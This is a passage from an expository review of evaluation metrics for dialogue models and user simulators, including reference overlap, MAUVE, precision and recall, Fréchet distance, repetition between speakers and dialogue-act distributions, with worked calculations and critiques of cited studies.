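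A model can score higher than a fresh human reply, so the human score is not a ceiling. Zhang and colleagues, who developed DialoGPT, held back a sixth human reply for each of their Reddit contexts. These replies had a BLEU-4 of 3.13% when scored against the other five. DialoGPT reached 6.05% with beam search, which looks for a highly probable reply instead of drawing one at random, and 2.31% without it. The researchers did not conclude that DialoGPT was more realistic than people. They argued that training pulls a model's replies towards the middle of all the things people might say, which is closer to most references than any one person's reply is.

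A small calculation shows why. Suppose 60% of people accept an invitation and 40% decline, and a reply scores 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise. A model that accepts 60% of the time, exactly as people do, has an expected score of $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. A model that always accepts scores 0.60. More generally, let $S(u)$ be the average similarity of a reply $u$ to the replies people give in context $c$. For any score that researchers average over replies, the model's expected score in that context is

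$$\sum_u p(u \mid c)\, S(u),$$

and this is largest when the model always gives the reply with the highest $S(u)$. A perfect copy of the human distribution $p^*$ would lose to a model that repeated the most typical answer. Extra references shrink the advantage without removing it. With five references and credit for matching any of them, the model that always accepts scores 0.99 and the faithful one 0.96.

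The human score therefore works better as a target. A model that scores well below it is missing things people would say in that context, and one that scores well above it is probably too predictable. DialoGPT with beam search fits the second description, since 51% of the word pairs in its output were distinct, compared with 67% in the human replies.

### Similarity scored by a language model

Recent work has mostly moved away from counting shared words. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, considered n-gram overlap inadequate where many replies are valid, so they asked people which of two replies fitted the conversation better. Most participants preferred the human-written reply in 20 of 23 turns. But this method measures which reply people judge better, and they could prefer a model's replies even if nobody would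 have given them.

Other researchers still compare each reply with the one a person gave, but have a language model judge the similarity. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares them on features such as stance and emotion, so "bad idea" and "not a good start" can count as the same objection. Across six collections, including news comments, book reviews and messages to chatbots, an 8-billion-parameter model without extra training averaged only 9.5 out of 100, and the best trained version only 13.2. The trained version scored 25.6 on Reddit replies about personal dilemmas and 6.1 on messages to chatbots.

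Wu and colleagues point out that a person might not give the same reply twice, so these figures don't show that the models are 87% wrong. They should be compared with the score a second human reply would get, which could be far below 100. When 111 people wrote their own answers to Reddit posts and then compared them with simulated ones, they gave the best model an average of 6.5 out of 10 for similarity. The paper is inconsistent about how many people found that model's reply at least mostly similar to their own, giving 55.9% in one place and 68.6% in another. Two judge models ranked the simulators in the same order on political posts, which suggests that the comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute scores.

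Reply length can also distort a language-model judge's scores. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, the judge lists the key points of the real reply, checks how many the simulated one conveys, and deducts marks for irrelevant additions. GPT-5 still scored notably high on Reddit, and the paper suggests this was probably because its long replies happened to cover more of the points. The deductions were meant to prevent this problem, which also arose with the long reply in the station example, but they evidently didn't do so completely.

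Some papers compare replies without requiring their content to match. *SimulatorArena* (2025) has GPT-4o rate from 1 to 5 how closely simulated messages resemble real ones in writing style and manner of interacting. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) labels each reply by whether it criticises the chatbot, then computes an F1 score over 9,484 turns for whether simulated and real users criticise at the same moments. Differences in wording don't affect this score, but even a perfect simulator would fall short of 1, because two people might well disagree about whether a given answer deserved a complaint.

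### Why the reference is still worth using

Despite their faults, overlap scores are the only scores discussed here that measure whether a reply fits its context in the way the real one did. If a model's replies were shuffled between conversations, their overlap with the references would normally fall, and the size of the fall shows how much the replies depended on their contexts. The model's perplexity on human text and a comparison of pooled replies would not change. Shuffled replies are also a stricter baseline than random web sentences, because any two turns from telephone calls are likely to share words like "yeah".

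Comparing a model's reply with the reference can also reveal errors that a comparison of style alone would miss. Wu and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to imitate people's replies copied their tone well but often took the opposite side. In a single conversation, another person might have held that opposite opinion. But if this keeps happening across thousands of conversations with known users, the model is misrepresenting those users' opinions.

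Molnar and colleagues found that the closer a model's replies came to the human rate of repeating earlier turns, the higher their BLEU and BERTScore tended to be, while their MAUVE scores tended to be lower. This is another point in favour of overlap scores, but the correlations were modest, about 0.4 at the strongest. The link is also partly automatic, because a reply that shares words with the reference will also share some of its repetitions.

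The highest BLEU that Molnar and colleagues recorded on the Map Task, where one speaker guides another along a drawn route, was 0.016, the same as for free conversation in Switchboard. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to work better on tasks that leave a speaker less choice. The Map Task seems to be one, but its speakers still have many ways to say what comes next.

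## MAUVE and other comparisons of whole sets of replies

MAUVE is the best-known way to compare a model's pooled replies with pooled human replies. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed it for long continuations of web pages, news articles and stories. Other researchers have since applied it to conversation, where the texts are much shorter and each one is a reply to somebody.

### From two sets of texts to one score

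MAUVE starts with a set of human texts and a set of model texts, usually of equal size. A separate language model, GPT-2 Large in the original work, turns each text into an embedding. A clustering algorithm then sorts the human and model embeddings together into $k$ groups of neighbours. Pillutla and colleagues used 500 clusters for 5,000 texts from each side. The histogram $P$ records the fraction of human texts that fall in each cluster, and $Q$ records the same for model texts. The rest of the calculation uses only these two histograms.

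MAUVE compares each histogram with a mixture of both, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$, because the KL divergence from one histogram directly to the other is infinite if the first has texts in a cluster where the second has none. The mixture is never empty where either histogram has texts. $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)$ is large when people often say things that the model rarely says, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)$ is large when the model often says things that people rarely say.

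For each $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the two divergences give one point on a curve,

$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)},\;\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)}\right),$$

where $c$ is a scaling constant, usually 5. The exponential turns a divergence of zero into 1 and a very large one into nearly 0.

Suppose there are only two clusters, one of brief acknowledgements and one of everything else. People's turns divide equally between them, so $P = (0.5, 0.5)$, while the model mostly acknowledges, with $Q = (0.9, 0.1)$. The equal mixture is $(0.7, 0.3)$, and

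$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R) = 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.3} \approx 0.087, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R) = 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.116.$$

With $c = 5$, the coordinates are 0.65 for missed human text and 0.56 for unhuman text. Other values of $\lambda$ give the rest of the curve. The coordinate for missed human text falls to 0.08 when the mixture is nearly all model text, and the coordinate for unhuman text falls to 0.16 when the mixture is nearly all human text. MAUVE is the area under the curve, about 0.67 here.

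Two identical histograms score 1. With $c = 5$, two sets with no clusters in common score about 0.004, because the area under their curve is 1/252.

### What moves the score besides resemblance

The scaling constant alone can change the score a great deal. The two histograms in the example score 0.67 with $c = 5$ but would score 0.97 with $c = 1$. Pillutla and colleagues chose 5 because it spread the scores of good and bad models over a readable range. The constant doesn't change which of two curves lies higher, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing which constant was used.

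Sample size matters because small samples give noisy histograms. With 5,000 human texts in 500 clusters, the average cluster holds ten texts, and that count would typically vary by about three by chance. Two samples from the same population would therefore have somewhat different histograms and score below 1. Using fewer clusters reduces this noise, but it also groups together texts that differ in important ways.

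Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022) worked out this trade-off in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*. For a closely related summary of the same divergences, they prove that with well-chosen clusters and $n$ texts per side the expected error is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} + \frac{k}{n} + \frac{1}{k},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The terms with $k/n$ come from having too few texts per cluster, and $1/k$ comes from having too few clusters. They also recommend adding half a text to every cluster's count before computing the histograms, which keeps a cluster from being empty by accident. This adjustment raises scores. Four sizes of GPT-2 that had scored between 0.878 and 0.940 in the original paper scored between 0.906 and 0.955 with it.

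The embedding model and the number of clusters seem to affect MAUVE's values more than its ranking of systems. In the original tests, replacing GPT-2's embeddings with those of RoBERTa, another language model, gave almost the same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.993), as did using any number of clusters from 100 to 5,000. But those systems ranged from extremely repetitive text that scored 0.02 to good text that scored 0.94, so almost any sensible setting would rank them correctly. A change of settings could more easily reverse the order of two similar models.

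Two models can also swap ranks when only the test data changes. Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, had models write comments on policy questions as if they belonged to various Swiss parties, and compared them with comments by real candidates. On one part of the data, Llama 3 without extra training scored 0.27 and GPT-4o scored 0.22. On another part, Llama 3 scored 0.03 and GPT-4o scored 0.25. The confidence intervals, which came from five draws of human comments, were at most 0.05 either way and did not indicate that a score could change so much between parts of the data.

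The random seed affects which texts the model writes and where the clustering starts. With 5,000 texts, changing it usually moves MAUVE by less than 0.02, which is small for a score of 0.9 but not for a score near zero. *Lost in Interpolation* (Nigam, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a modified small diffusion language model had up to twice the MAUVE of the original. But all the scores lie between 0.009 and 0.041, close to what two unrelated sets of texts get with the usual constant. Over three seeds, the MAUVE intervals for the versions overlapped, while generative perplexity separated the versions clearly.

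MAUVE scores of 0.7 in one paper and 0.5 in another do not show which model writes more like people. Scores are comparable only when they are computed with the same human texts, the same settings and the same number of texts.

### Agreement with human raters

To validate MAUVE, Pillutla and colleagues had 214 crowd workers compare pairs of web-page continuations. People wrote some of the continuations, and four sizes of GPT-2 generated the rest, each using both plain sampling and top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens. The workers' choices were used to rank the eight model settings by how human-like their text was. This ranking had a correlation of 0.952 with MAUVE's ranking and 0.810 with a ranking by how close each setting's generative perplexity was to the perplexity of human text.

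They also tried to get good scores on both measures with bad text. Their program started each text with random tokens, then chose the rest to bring the perplexity as close as possible to that of human text. The result was gibberish with a perplexity of 12.55, close to the 12.60 of human text, but its MAUVE was at most 0.06.

In the later, more cautious paper, Pillutla and colleagues report a correlation of 0.857 after shifting each score up or down by one standard deviation, in whatever combination lowers the correlation most. They also list the two pairs of settings that MAUVE and the raters ranked differently. MAUVE scored GPT-2 Medium with top-p sampling above GPT-2 XL with plain sampling, 0.936 to 0.908, while people found the XL text more human-like. It also scored GPT-2 Small with top-p sampling above GPT-2 Large with plain sampling. In both cases, the smaller model scored higher because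 its sampling was more conservative. This could matter for studies of dialogue, since some researchers deliberately use plain sampling.

People may still be able to tell model text from human text when MAUVE is high. The best setting had a MAUVE of 0.955, but on the scale fitted to the raters' choices it scored 15.7, compared with 47.3 for human text and −30.8 for the worst setting. The best setting was about as far below human text as it was above a middling setting. All this evidence comes from eight settings of one old family of models writing up to 256 tokens of web text, and it doesn't show that MAUVE ranks conversational replies as people would.

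### What the clusters register

In *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) investigated why MAUVE agrees with raters. They replaced the area under the curve with older, simpler divergences between the same two histograms, and two of these agreed with the raters slightly better. When they computed the divergences from estimated probabilities of the texts themselves, without clusters, all of them agreed less well. MAUVE therefore works because of its embedding and clustering, and the curve adds little.

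They also show that the histograms are a poor stand-in for the full distributions of texts. The divergence between those splits exactly into two parts,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + \sum_j P_j\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid j)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid j)\big),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the distributions over human and model texts, and $p(\cdot \mid j)$ and $q(\cdot \mid j)$ are the same distributions within cluster $j$. A histogram contains nothing about the second part. If "yeah" and "yes, certainly" end up in the same cluster, a model can always use the formal version without losing anything.

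To find out which differences move texts to other clusters, Pimentel and colleagues took 5,000 human-written web texts, altered half of them and compared them with the rest. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" hardly changed the result. By this measure, the texts without articles were closer to human writing than GPT-2 XL's texts were. Cutting each text to a third of its length had a larger effect. Removing all very common words, or shuffling the words in each text, made the texts look completely different from the unaltered ones.

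Pimentel and colleagues suggest that this insensitivity to small errors may be useful for ranking modern models, which rarely make grammatical mistakes. It's more of a drawback for conversation, because people who write to chatbots drop articles and other words. A user simulator should reproduce this habit, and MAUVE may not detect whether it does.

### Shuffled replies get the same score

If a researcher embeds only the replies, MAUVE cannot measure whether they fit their contexts. Let $\pi(c)$ be the share of test cases with context $c$. The model's pooled replies are then a sample from the average

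$$\bar{p}(u) = \sum_c \pi(c)\, p(u \mid c),$$

and very different models can have the same average. This is why shuffling the replies among the contexts leaves the score unchanged. A chatbot that ignored its partner and returned a random human turn from some other conversation would score as well as a person.

For example, suppose half the contexts end with "Are you coming?" and half with "What time?" People answer "yeah" to the first question and "at eight" to the second. A model that picks between these answers at random will use each half the time, just as people do, and score 1. If the researcher embedded question and answer together and each combination had its own cluster, people would fill two of the four clusters, the model would fill all four, and the score would fall to about 0.28.

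Pillutla and colleagues embedded the prompt together with the continuation, and there is some evidence that this helps. When Pimentel and colleagues randomly swapped the first halves of texts, so that each text began on one subject and ended on another, the divergence from the unaltered texts rose. This suggests that the clusters depend to some extent on whether a text is coherent.

It is less clear that this works for conversation. The web-text prompts were 35 tokens long and the continuations up to 1,024, whereas in conversation nine turns of context may precede a single "yeah". If the human and model texts include the same contexts, they are mostly identical, which probably pushes the score towards 1 whatever the model's reply. The clusters may also form around topics, so an absurd reply in a conversation about music could still fall in the music cluster.

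A researcher can test for this by scoring intact human conversations against human conversations with shuffled replies. If that score is not clearly lower than the score between two sets of intact conversations, embedding the context hasn't solved the problem.

### How high do people score against people?

*GEMCo* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026), a study of German e-mail counselling, is a good example of how to report MAUVE. Real counselling messages are too private to publish, so the team built a substitute corpus of 86 conversations, written by counsellors and by students who played clients. To test the corpus, they fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on its counsellor messages. Both that model and the original model, which was given a detailed counsellor prompt, then wrote a reply at each of 325 counsellor turns in 124 real conversations not used in training.

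They randomly split the real conversations into two halves of about 162 counsellor turns each. They then compared the human replies from one half with three sets of replies from the other half, and repeated this for 50 splits. Every comparison used 25 clusters and the same embedding model, which received each reply without its context.

| Human replies compared with | MAUVE, mean and standard deviation |
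|---|---|
| Other human replies | 0.818 ± 0.074 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.742 ± 0.092 |
| Off-the-shelf model | 0.214 ± 0.056 |

Human replies scored only 0.818 against other human replies, on a scale from 0 to 1, because the samples were small and the two halves came from different clients with different problems. That is the highest score one could realistically expect from a model here, so it is a better reference point than 1. The fine-tuned model came close to it with 0.742, while the off-the-shelf model scored far lower, at 0.214.

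When Steigerwald and colleagues gave a judge model the conversation and two possible replies, it preferred the counsellor's reply to the fine-tuned model's in 68% of comparisons. This result probably differs from MAUVE's because only the judge model had the conversation as context.

The ceiling applies only to the comparison it was calculated for. With all 325 replies on each side, the fine-tuned model scored 0.907, above the ceiling from the smaller samples. The increase probably comes partly from having more replies per cluster and partly from having the same conversations on both sides, which the split had prevented. For whole messages from both clients and counsellors, the human ceiling was 0.940, and the substitute corpus scored 0.560 against the real one.

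Steigerwald and colleagues also compared the real messages with two English collections of counselling talk, which scored between 0.004 and 0.005. They describe their own corpus as two orders of magnitude closer to the real messages than the English collections. But any two sets that share no clusters score 0.004, so the score can't measure how far the English collections are from the real messages, and the ratio between the scores means little.

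The most striking control split the real messages at the median length and compared the short half with the long half. The MAUVE score was 0.060. Short and long messages may also differ in purpose, such as thanking a counsellor or describing a family conflict, but the result shows how far MAUVE can fall even when people wrote all the text.

*Distributional Metrics for Evaluating Spoken Conversational Systems* (2026) builds fixed comparison points into the score itself. It proposes measuring one feature of conversation at a time, with a number for each turn, and comparing the distribution $T$ of those numbers with a human reference $R$ and with a deliberately different set of conversations $A$. The score is

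$$100 \times \frac{d(T, A)}{d(T, R) + d(T, A)},$$

where $d$ is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which lines up the two distributions' quantiles and takes the root of the average squared gap. A system that matches people scores 100, and one that matches the different set scores 0. This is easier to interpret than a bare distance, but the score depends on the choice of $A$. A system very far from both sets would also score around 50, the same as one halfway between them.

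### Precision and recall for sets of replies

MAUVE's single score reflects both how much human text a model fails to cover and how much of its output is unlike human text, so models with opposite faults can get the same score. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with news articles. The reference set contained world news and sport. One test set contained only world news, and another contained world news, sport, business and science in equal parts. The two test sets got almost identical MAUVE scores, although the first was too narrow and the second too broad.

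They therefore report two numbers, precision and recall, using a method from research on image generation. They embed 4,000 human and 4,000 model texts with GPT-2 Large and reduce the embeddings to the dimensions that hold 90% of the variance. Around each human text they draw a ball that reaches its fourth-nearest human neighbour. Together, these balls approximate the region that human writing occupies. Precision is the share of model texts inside this region. Recall is the share of human texts inside the balls drawn in the same way around the model texts.

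The set with only world news had low recall, and the set with four subjects had low precision. Among language models that continued web pages, instruction-tuned models had higher precision and lower recall than base models. The instruction-tuned models mostly wrote things that a person might write, but covered less of what people write.

These measures record whether a kind of text occurs at all, not how often. The model in the earlier example gives brief acknowledgements 90% of the time, while people do so half the time. With enough samples, both kinds of turn lie in both the human and the model regions, so precision and recall would both be near 1, although MAUVE is 0.67. A second model that matches people exactly, except that 2% of its replies are gibberish, has a precision of 0.98 and a MAUVE of about 0.99. It therefore scores much higher than the first model on MAUVE but slightly lower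 on precision.

Le Bronnec and colleagues acknowledge that outliers are also a problem. A very unusual human text has no close neighbours, so its ball is huge, and strange model texts may fall inside it and count as human. Collections of messages to chatbots seem especially prone to this because a few messages are thousands of tokens long. Using more neighbours also makes the balls larger, which pushes both measures towards 1. The scores stabilised at about 3,000 texts per side, which is more than many dialogue studies have.

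Le Bronnec and colleagues checked their measures against ratings by GPT-3.5 rather than by people. Recall correlated with GPT-3.5's ratings of variety, but precision correlated with its ratings of quality only after they excluded the instruction-tuned models.

### The Fréchet distance for dialogue

Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2021) developed a distribution metric specifically for conversation in *Assessing Dialogue Systems with Distribution Distances*. They embed each context and reply together, so shuffling the replies can change the result. Instead of sorting the embeddings into clusters, they summarise each set by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the embeddings spread and in which directions. If both sets follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, the squared Fréchet distance between the human set $r$ and the generated set $g$ is

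$$\|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

Xiang and colleagues print the first term without the square. In one dimension, the formula is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Lower scores are better, and there is no upper limit.

Xiang and colleagues compared the distance with human ratings of chatbots on six small collections. With RoBERTa embeddings, the rank correlations ranged from 0.80 to 1.00, while BERTScore's ranged from 0.60 to 0.86. With embeddings from BERT, a similar but older model, the distance did much worse on some collections, and on one the correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.40. They suggest that RoBERTa's embeddings are closer to a Gaussian, and a test of each dimension gave some support for this.

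These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests. One collection covered only four chatbots, so a random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of being exactly right. The collections had 60 to 150 samples each, too few to estimate reliably how hundreds of embedding dimensions vary together. The raters also judged the quality of replies, not whether they seemed human. On a collection with separate ratings for relevance, the RoBERTa version reached a correlation of 0.976. Embedding the context may have helped, but one version of BERTScore reached the same figure without using the context.

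The Fréchet distance and MAUVE can disagree when human replies fall into separate groups. Suppose that, along some dimension, half the human replies lie near −1 and half near +1. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation 1. A model whose replies form a single bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would have a Fréchet distance of zero, although many of its replies lie in the middle, where there are no human replies. MAUVE would detect this difference if its clusters were small enough. But MAUVE ignores how far apart clusters are, so a reply just across a cluster boundary counts as much as one that resembles nothing a person would say. The Fréchet distance penalizes a near miss less.

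Pillutla and colleagues found that MAUVE and the Fréchet distance disagreed about GPT-2's continuations as they grew longer. Long texts by GPT-2 tend to wander off the subject, and MAUVE fell steadily with length, while the Fréchet distance improved.

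## Repetition between speakers and other statistics of conversation

Researchers measure how much a reply takes from earlier turns by counting the words and phrases it shares with them, then comparing the counts for a model with those for people. Perplexity, overlap with the reference and comparisons of pooled replies do not measure this directly. Researchers also compare how often models and people perform actions such as asking a question, saying "uh-huh" or ending the conversation.

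### Why people repeat each other

Psychologists have several explanations for why people reuse each other's words in conversation. One is *priming*, in which a word or sentence pattern becomes easier to produce when someone has just heard or said it. Partners also develop shared routines, which save them from working out a new phrasing each time. They agree on names for things too, so once both have called a place on a map "the burnt forest", switching to "the dead trees" could suggest a different place.

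Repetition probably helps the listener too, since familiar sequences are easier to predict. In *Construction Repetition Reduces Information Rate in Dialogue*, Giulianelli, Sinclair and Fernández (2022) searched 187 two-person conversations from the Spoken British National Corpus for sequences of at least three words that occurred at least three times in the same conversation. The median conversation contained 149 occurrences of such sequences. About nine in ten were general phrases such as "I don't know", and the rest named a topic, such as "playing table tennis".

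They then had GPT-2 predict the conversations, updating the model after every turn. Words in the repeated sequences carried about 2 bits less information than words in other sequences, which means GPT-2 typically gave them four times the probability. Part of this gap comes from how they chose the sequences, because anything people say three times in one conversation is likely to be a common phrase. But the information fell further as a sequence recurred, which the choice of common phrases explains less easily. GPT-2's predictions are only indirect evidence about human listeners.

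Evaluators of written text treat repetition as a fault because language models can get stuck in loops, writing the same sentence repeatedly. Penalizing all repetition stops the loops but also makes a model less likely to reuse its partner's phrases. Giulianelli and colleagues recommend preventing the loops without suppressing the kinds of repetition found in human conversation. Molnar and colleagues review earlier experiments which found that people generally prefer generated dialogue that reuses more of the partner's language, but that too much reuse sounds unnatural.

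### Vocabulary overlap and construction overlap

Vocabulary overlap (VO) is the share of a turn's words that also occur in an earlier turn. Construction overlap (CO) counts shared sequences instead of single words. With $W_c$ and $W_p$ for the sets of words in the current and previous turn, and $C_c$ and $C_p$ for the constructions in each,

$$\mathrm{VO} = \frac{|W_c \cap W_p|}{|W_c|}, \qquad \mathrm{CO} = \frac{|C_c \cap C_p|}{|W_c|}.$$

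Suppose one speaker says "you went down past the burnt forest" and the other answers "okay right down past the burnt forest". Five of the answer's seven words are in the earlier turn, so VO is 5/7, or 0.71. The two turns share one construction, "down past the burnt forest", so CO is 1/7, or 0.14.

If the answer had been "the forest burnt down in times past", VO would still be 5/7, because the same five words recur. But CO would be zero, because no two of them are next to each other in the same order as before. CO is therefore better for distinguishing a reused phrase from words that recur by chance.

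In CO, a five-word construction counts no more than a two-word one. Shorter constructions inside a longer one can also count separately, so if the speakers had used "the burnt forest" on its own elsewhere, the example might score 2/7. This is probably how one turn in the Map Task reached a CO of 2.8, although CO looks like a proportion.

Molnar and colleagues found the constructions with *dialign*, a program that Dubuisson Duplessis, Langlet and colleagues describe in *Towards alignment strategies in human-agent interactions based on measures of lexical repetitions* (2021). It lists the word sequences in a transcript that both speakers used. It looks for the same wording, so it would not match "the burnt forest" with "the forest that burnt". Molnar and colleagues then removed single words, sequences that ran across punctuation, and sequences in which more than half the words were fillers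 such as "um".

Average vocabulary overlap (VO) was 0.13 in both corpora, the Switchboard telephone calls and the Map Task dialogues. Average construction overlap (CO) was 0.004 in Switchboard and 0.024 in the Map Task, six times as high. People guiding each other along a route evidently reuse many more phrases than people chatting, and VO alone would not have shown this difference.

The median CO was zero in both corpora. A model could match the human mean by repeating a short phrase in many replies or by copying a few earlier turns whole, so comparing the spread of CO as well as the mean is useful.

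### Who repeats whom, how soon, and how specifically

Molnar and colleagues also compared how much people repeated their partner with how much they repeated themselves. CO was higher with the partner's turns, while VO was higher with the speaker's own. The CO result follows partly from the definition, because a phrase counts as a construction only if both speakers use it. If a construction occurs just twice, one speaker must be repeating the other. VO has no such restriction, so it is a fairer measure of how much people repeat themselves.

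Human repetition also declines with distance when measured by CO, which fell by about 0.001 with each additional turn between the two being compared. That drop is large relative to the averages of 0.004 and 0.024. It was steeper when speakers repeated their partner, and VO did not decline. Earlier work on entire Switchboard calls had found no decay. Molnar and colleagues, who looked at ten turns at a time, suggest that speakers may use a phrase in several short bursts over a call, which would hide the decay in an analysis of the whole call.

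Some repeated phrases belong to a particular conversation and others occur everywhere. Molnar and colleagues measure this specificity with *pointwise mutual information* (PMI). For a construction $c$ in a ten-turn sample $s$,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(c, s) = \log_2 \frac{P(c \mid s)}{P(c)}.$$

If "the burnt forest" made up 2% of the constructions in one sample and 0.02% of those in the whole corpus, it would be 100 times as common in that sample and have a PMI of 6.6 bits. A phrase like "you know" might be equally common in every sample and have a PMI near zero. Average PMI was 6.8 bits in Switchboard and 7.2 in the Map Task. Such figures are hard to compare across corpora because a construction found in only one sample gets the highest possible PMI, and that maximum rises with the size of the corpus.

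Because the aim is to match the human value, Molnar and colleagues scored each model by the absolute difference between its CO or VO and the human value. A model with a CO of 0.008 on Switchboard would score the same as one with a CO of zero.

Repetition rates vary among human speakers, however. *Construction coordination in first and second language acquisition* (Sinclair and Fernández, 2021) compared conversations between fluent adults with dialogues involving children learning to talk and people learning a second language. The learners' dialogues had a richer set of shared constructions, but the speakers used them at a lower rate than fluent adults did. A simulated language learner that repeated constructions as often as a fluent adult would therefore be unrealistic.

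### Do recent models adapt to their partner?

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had a model take over one speaker's part in an existing conversation from the sixth turn on. They tested 16 models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned, on three corpora: film scripts, radio interviews and the invented practice dialogues of DailyDialog. They compared the turn just before each model reply with the reply itself, the human turn it replaced and a turn chosen at random.

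In 79.2% of the 48 combinations of model and corpus, the model's replies reused significantly more of the previous turn's words than the human replies did. In 62.5%, the model's replies were significantly closer to the previous turn in length than the human replies were. DailyDialog was the only corpus where human speakers matched their partner's length better than random turns did. Base models generally adapted more than instruction-tuned models, so the instruction-tuned models were often closer to people. The exception was proper nouns, which instruction-tuned models repeated from the previous turn too often.

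Some of this apparent adaptation arises because a model rarely uses certain words. Blevins and colleagues also compared how often successive turns used small grammatical words such as articles and quantifiers ("some", "many"). Only 27% of human turns contained a quantifier. The largest base model used quantifiers even less often, and the gap was similar whether or not its partner had just used one. Since most turns have no quantifiers, a model that rarely writes them will usually match its partner without adapting.

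The generation settings also affect the results. Blevins and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.4 and stopped replies at 40 tokens, which is shorter than the average radio turn of 48 words. All three corpora are scripted or tightly structured, so the human baseline may differ from that of spontaneous talk.

Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, studied grammar over much longer stretches. They had GPT-4o talk to itself about what makes a day good, with instructions that gave each side a character with a different style. They paired each of 17 characters with every other, which produced 136 conversations, and discarded 12 that ended in repeating patterns.

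One way to measure repetition between speakers is to take each grammatical rule used in the second half of a conversation, such as a noun phrase made of an article and a noun, and check whether the other speaker used it in the first half. The same check against the first half of an unrelated conversation provides a baseline. In Switchboard, a rule of average frequency had about 26% higher odds of appearing in the partner's first half than in the unrelated one (a regression coefficient of 0.228). For GPT-4o, the odds were 22% higher (0.198). The human and model effects are similar, but the GPT-4o estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 36%. Excluding the conversations that got stuck also removed the most extreme cases of repetition.

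Kandra and colleagues then generated 520 conversations between two of the characters, kept 506, and found that the characters' grammar became steadily more similar. The characters could have been adapting to each other, but since both are the same underlying model, each could also have been drifting back to its usual style as its instructions got further back in the conversation. The comparison with unrelated conversations largely rules out drift as an explanation for the main result, but the follow-up didn't include that comparison.

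In *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether two speakers' sentences become more alike in complexity as they talk. Their four measures included the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree and the average distance between words that depend on each other. They divided each conversation into eight parts and counted it as converging if the gap between the speakers was smaller in the last part than in the first and had narrowed at least twice along the way. They also shuffled the turns within each conversation to see how often this would happen by chance.

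In 50 German conversations where one person explained a board game to another, 76% converged on one measure, compared with 48% after shuffling. Wang and colleagues report convergence in four of five human corpora and in neither of two collections of people's chats with language models. These counts overstate the contrast, because a corpus qualified if any one of four measures reached a significance level of 0.1. After correcting for four tests at the usual 0.05 level, only two human corpora would pass, and they have just 50 and 33 conversations. In the largest human corpus, 1,855 everyday English conversations, only 39% converged on the measure used in the board-game comparison, compared with 48% after shuffling. The English chats with models also converged less often than their shuffled versions, but the gap was smaller, at 41% and 47%.

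When Wang and colleagues compared the overall pattern of all four measures, the people and models in the chats did grow more alike, and so did the speakers in one human corpus. A model can appear to adapt more than people, as much as people or not at all, depending on whether the researcher looks at words, grammatical rules or complexity.

A classifier using the complexity measures distinguished the everyday human conversations from the chats with 96% accuracy. But one set was transcribed speech and the other was typed messages. A classifier given little more than the length of the conversation also reached 96%, so this accuracy is poor evidence of anything distinctive about the models' language.

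### Questions, statements and backchannels

A *dialogue act* is what a turn does in a conversation, such as asking, answering or agreeing. A very common act is the *backchannel*, a brief "uh-huh" or "yeah" that a listener says to show attention without taking over. Annotators have labelled the acts in many Switchboard calls, so researchers can compare a model's mix of acts with that of real callers.

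Maitra, French and von der Wense (2025, *Dialogue Acts as a Lens on Human–LLM Interaction*) prompted two older instruction-tuned models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, with 30 utterances from a call and had them write the next one. A classifier then labelled the human and model turns.

| Dialogue act | People | Llama 2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of fact or experience | 35% | 18% | 18% |
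| Statement of opinion | 24% | 36% | 35% |
| Yes-no question | 18% | 27% | 29% |
| Backchannel | 12% | 14% | 12% |

The models seem to give too many opinions and ask too many questions. However, Maitra and colleagues describe using 1,000 transcripts, while the percentages appear to come from far fewer turns. Llama 2's percentages match counts of 4, 8, 6 and 3 out of 22, and Mistral's match counts of 3, 6, 5 and 2 out of 17. The reported precision and recall also fit samples of about this size. With so few turns, changing one or two labels would noticeably change the percentages, so the table is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about the models.

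Maitra and colleagues write that the models produce too few backchannels, but in their table the models' share is about the same as the human share. The models differ from people in where they place backchannels. Llama 2 gave one in only 20% of the cases where the person had given one. Some mismatch in placement is normal, but a comparison of overall shares would miss it entirely.

### Simulated telephone calls

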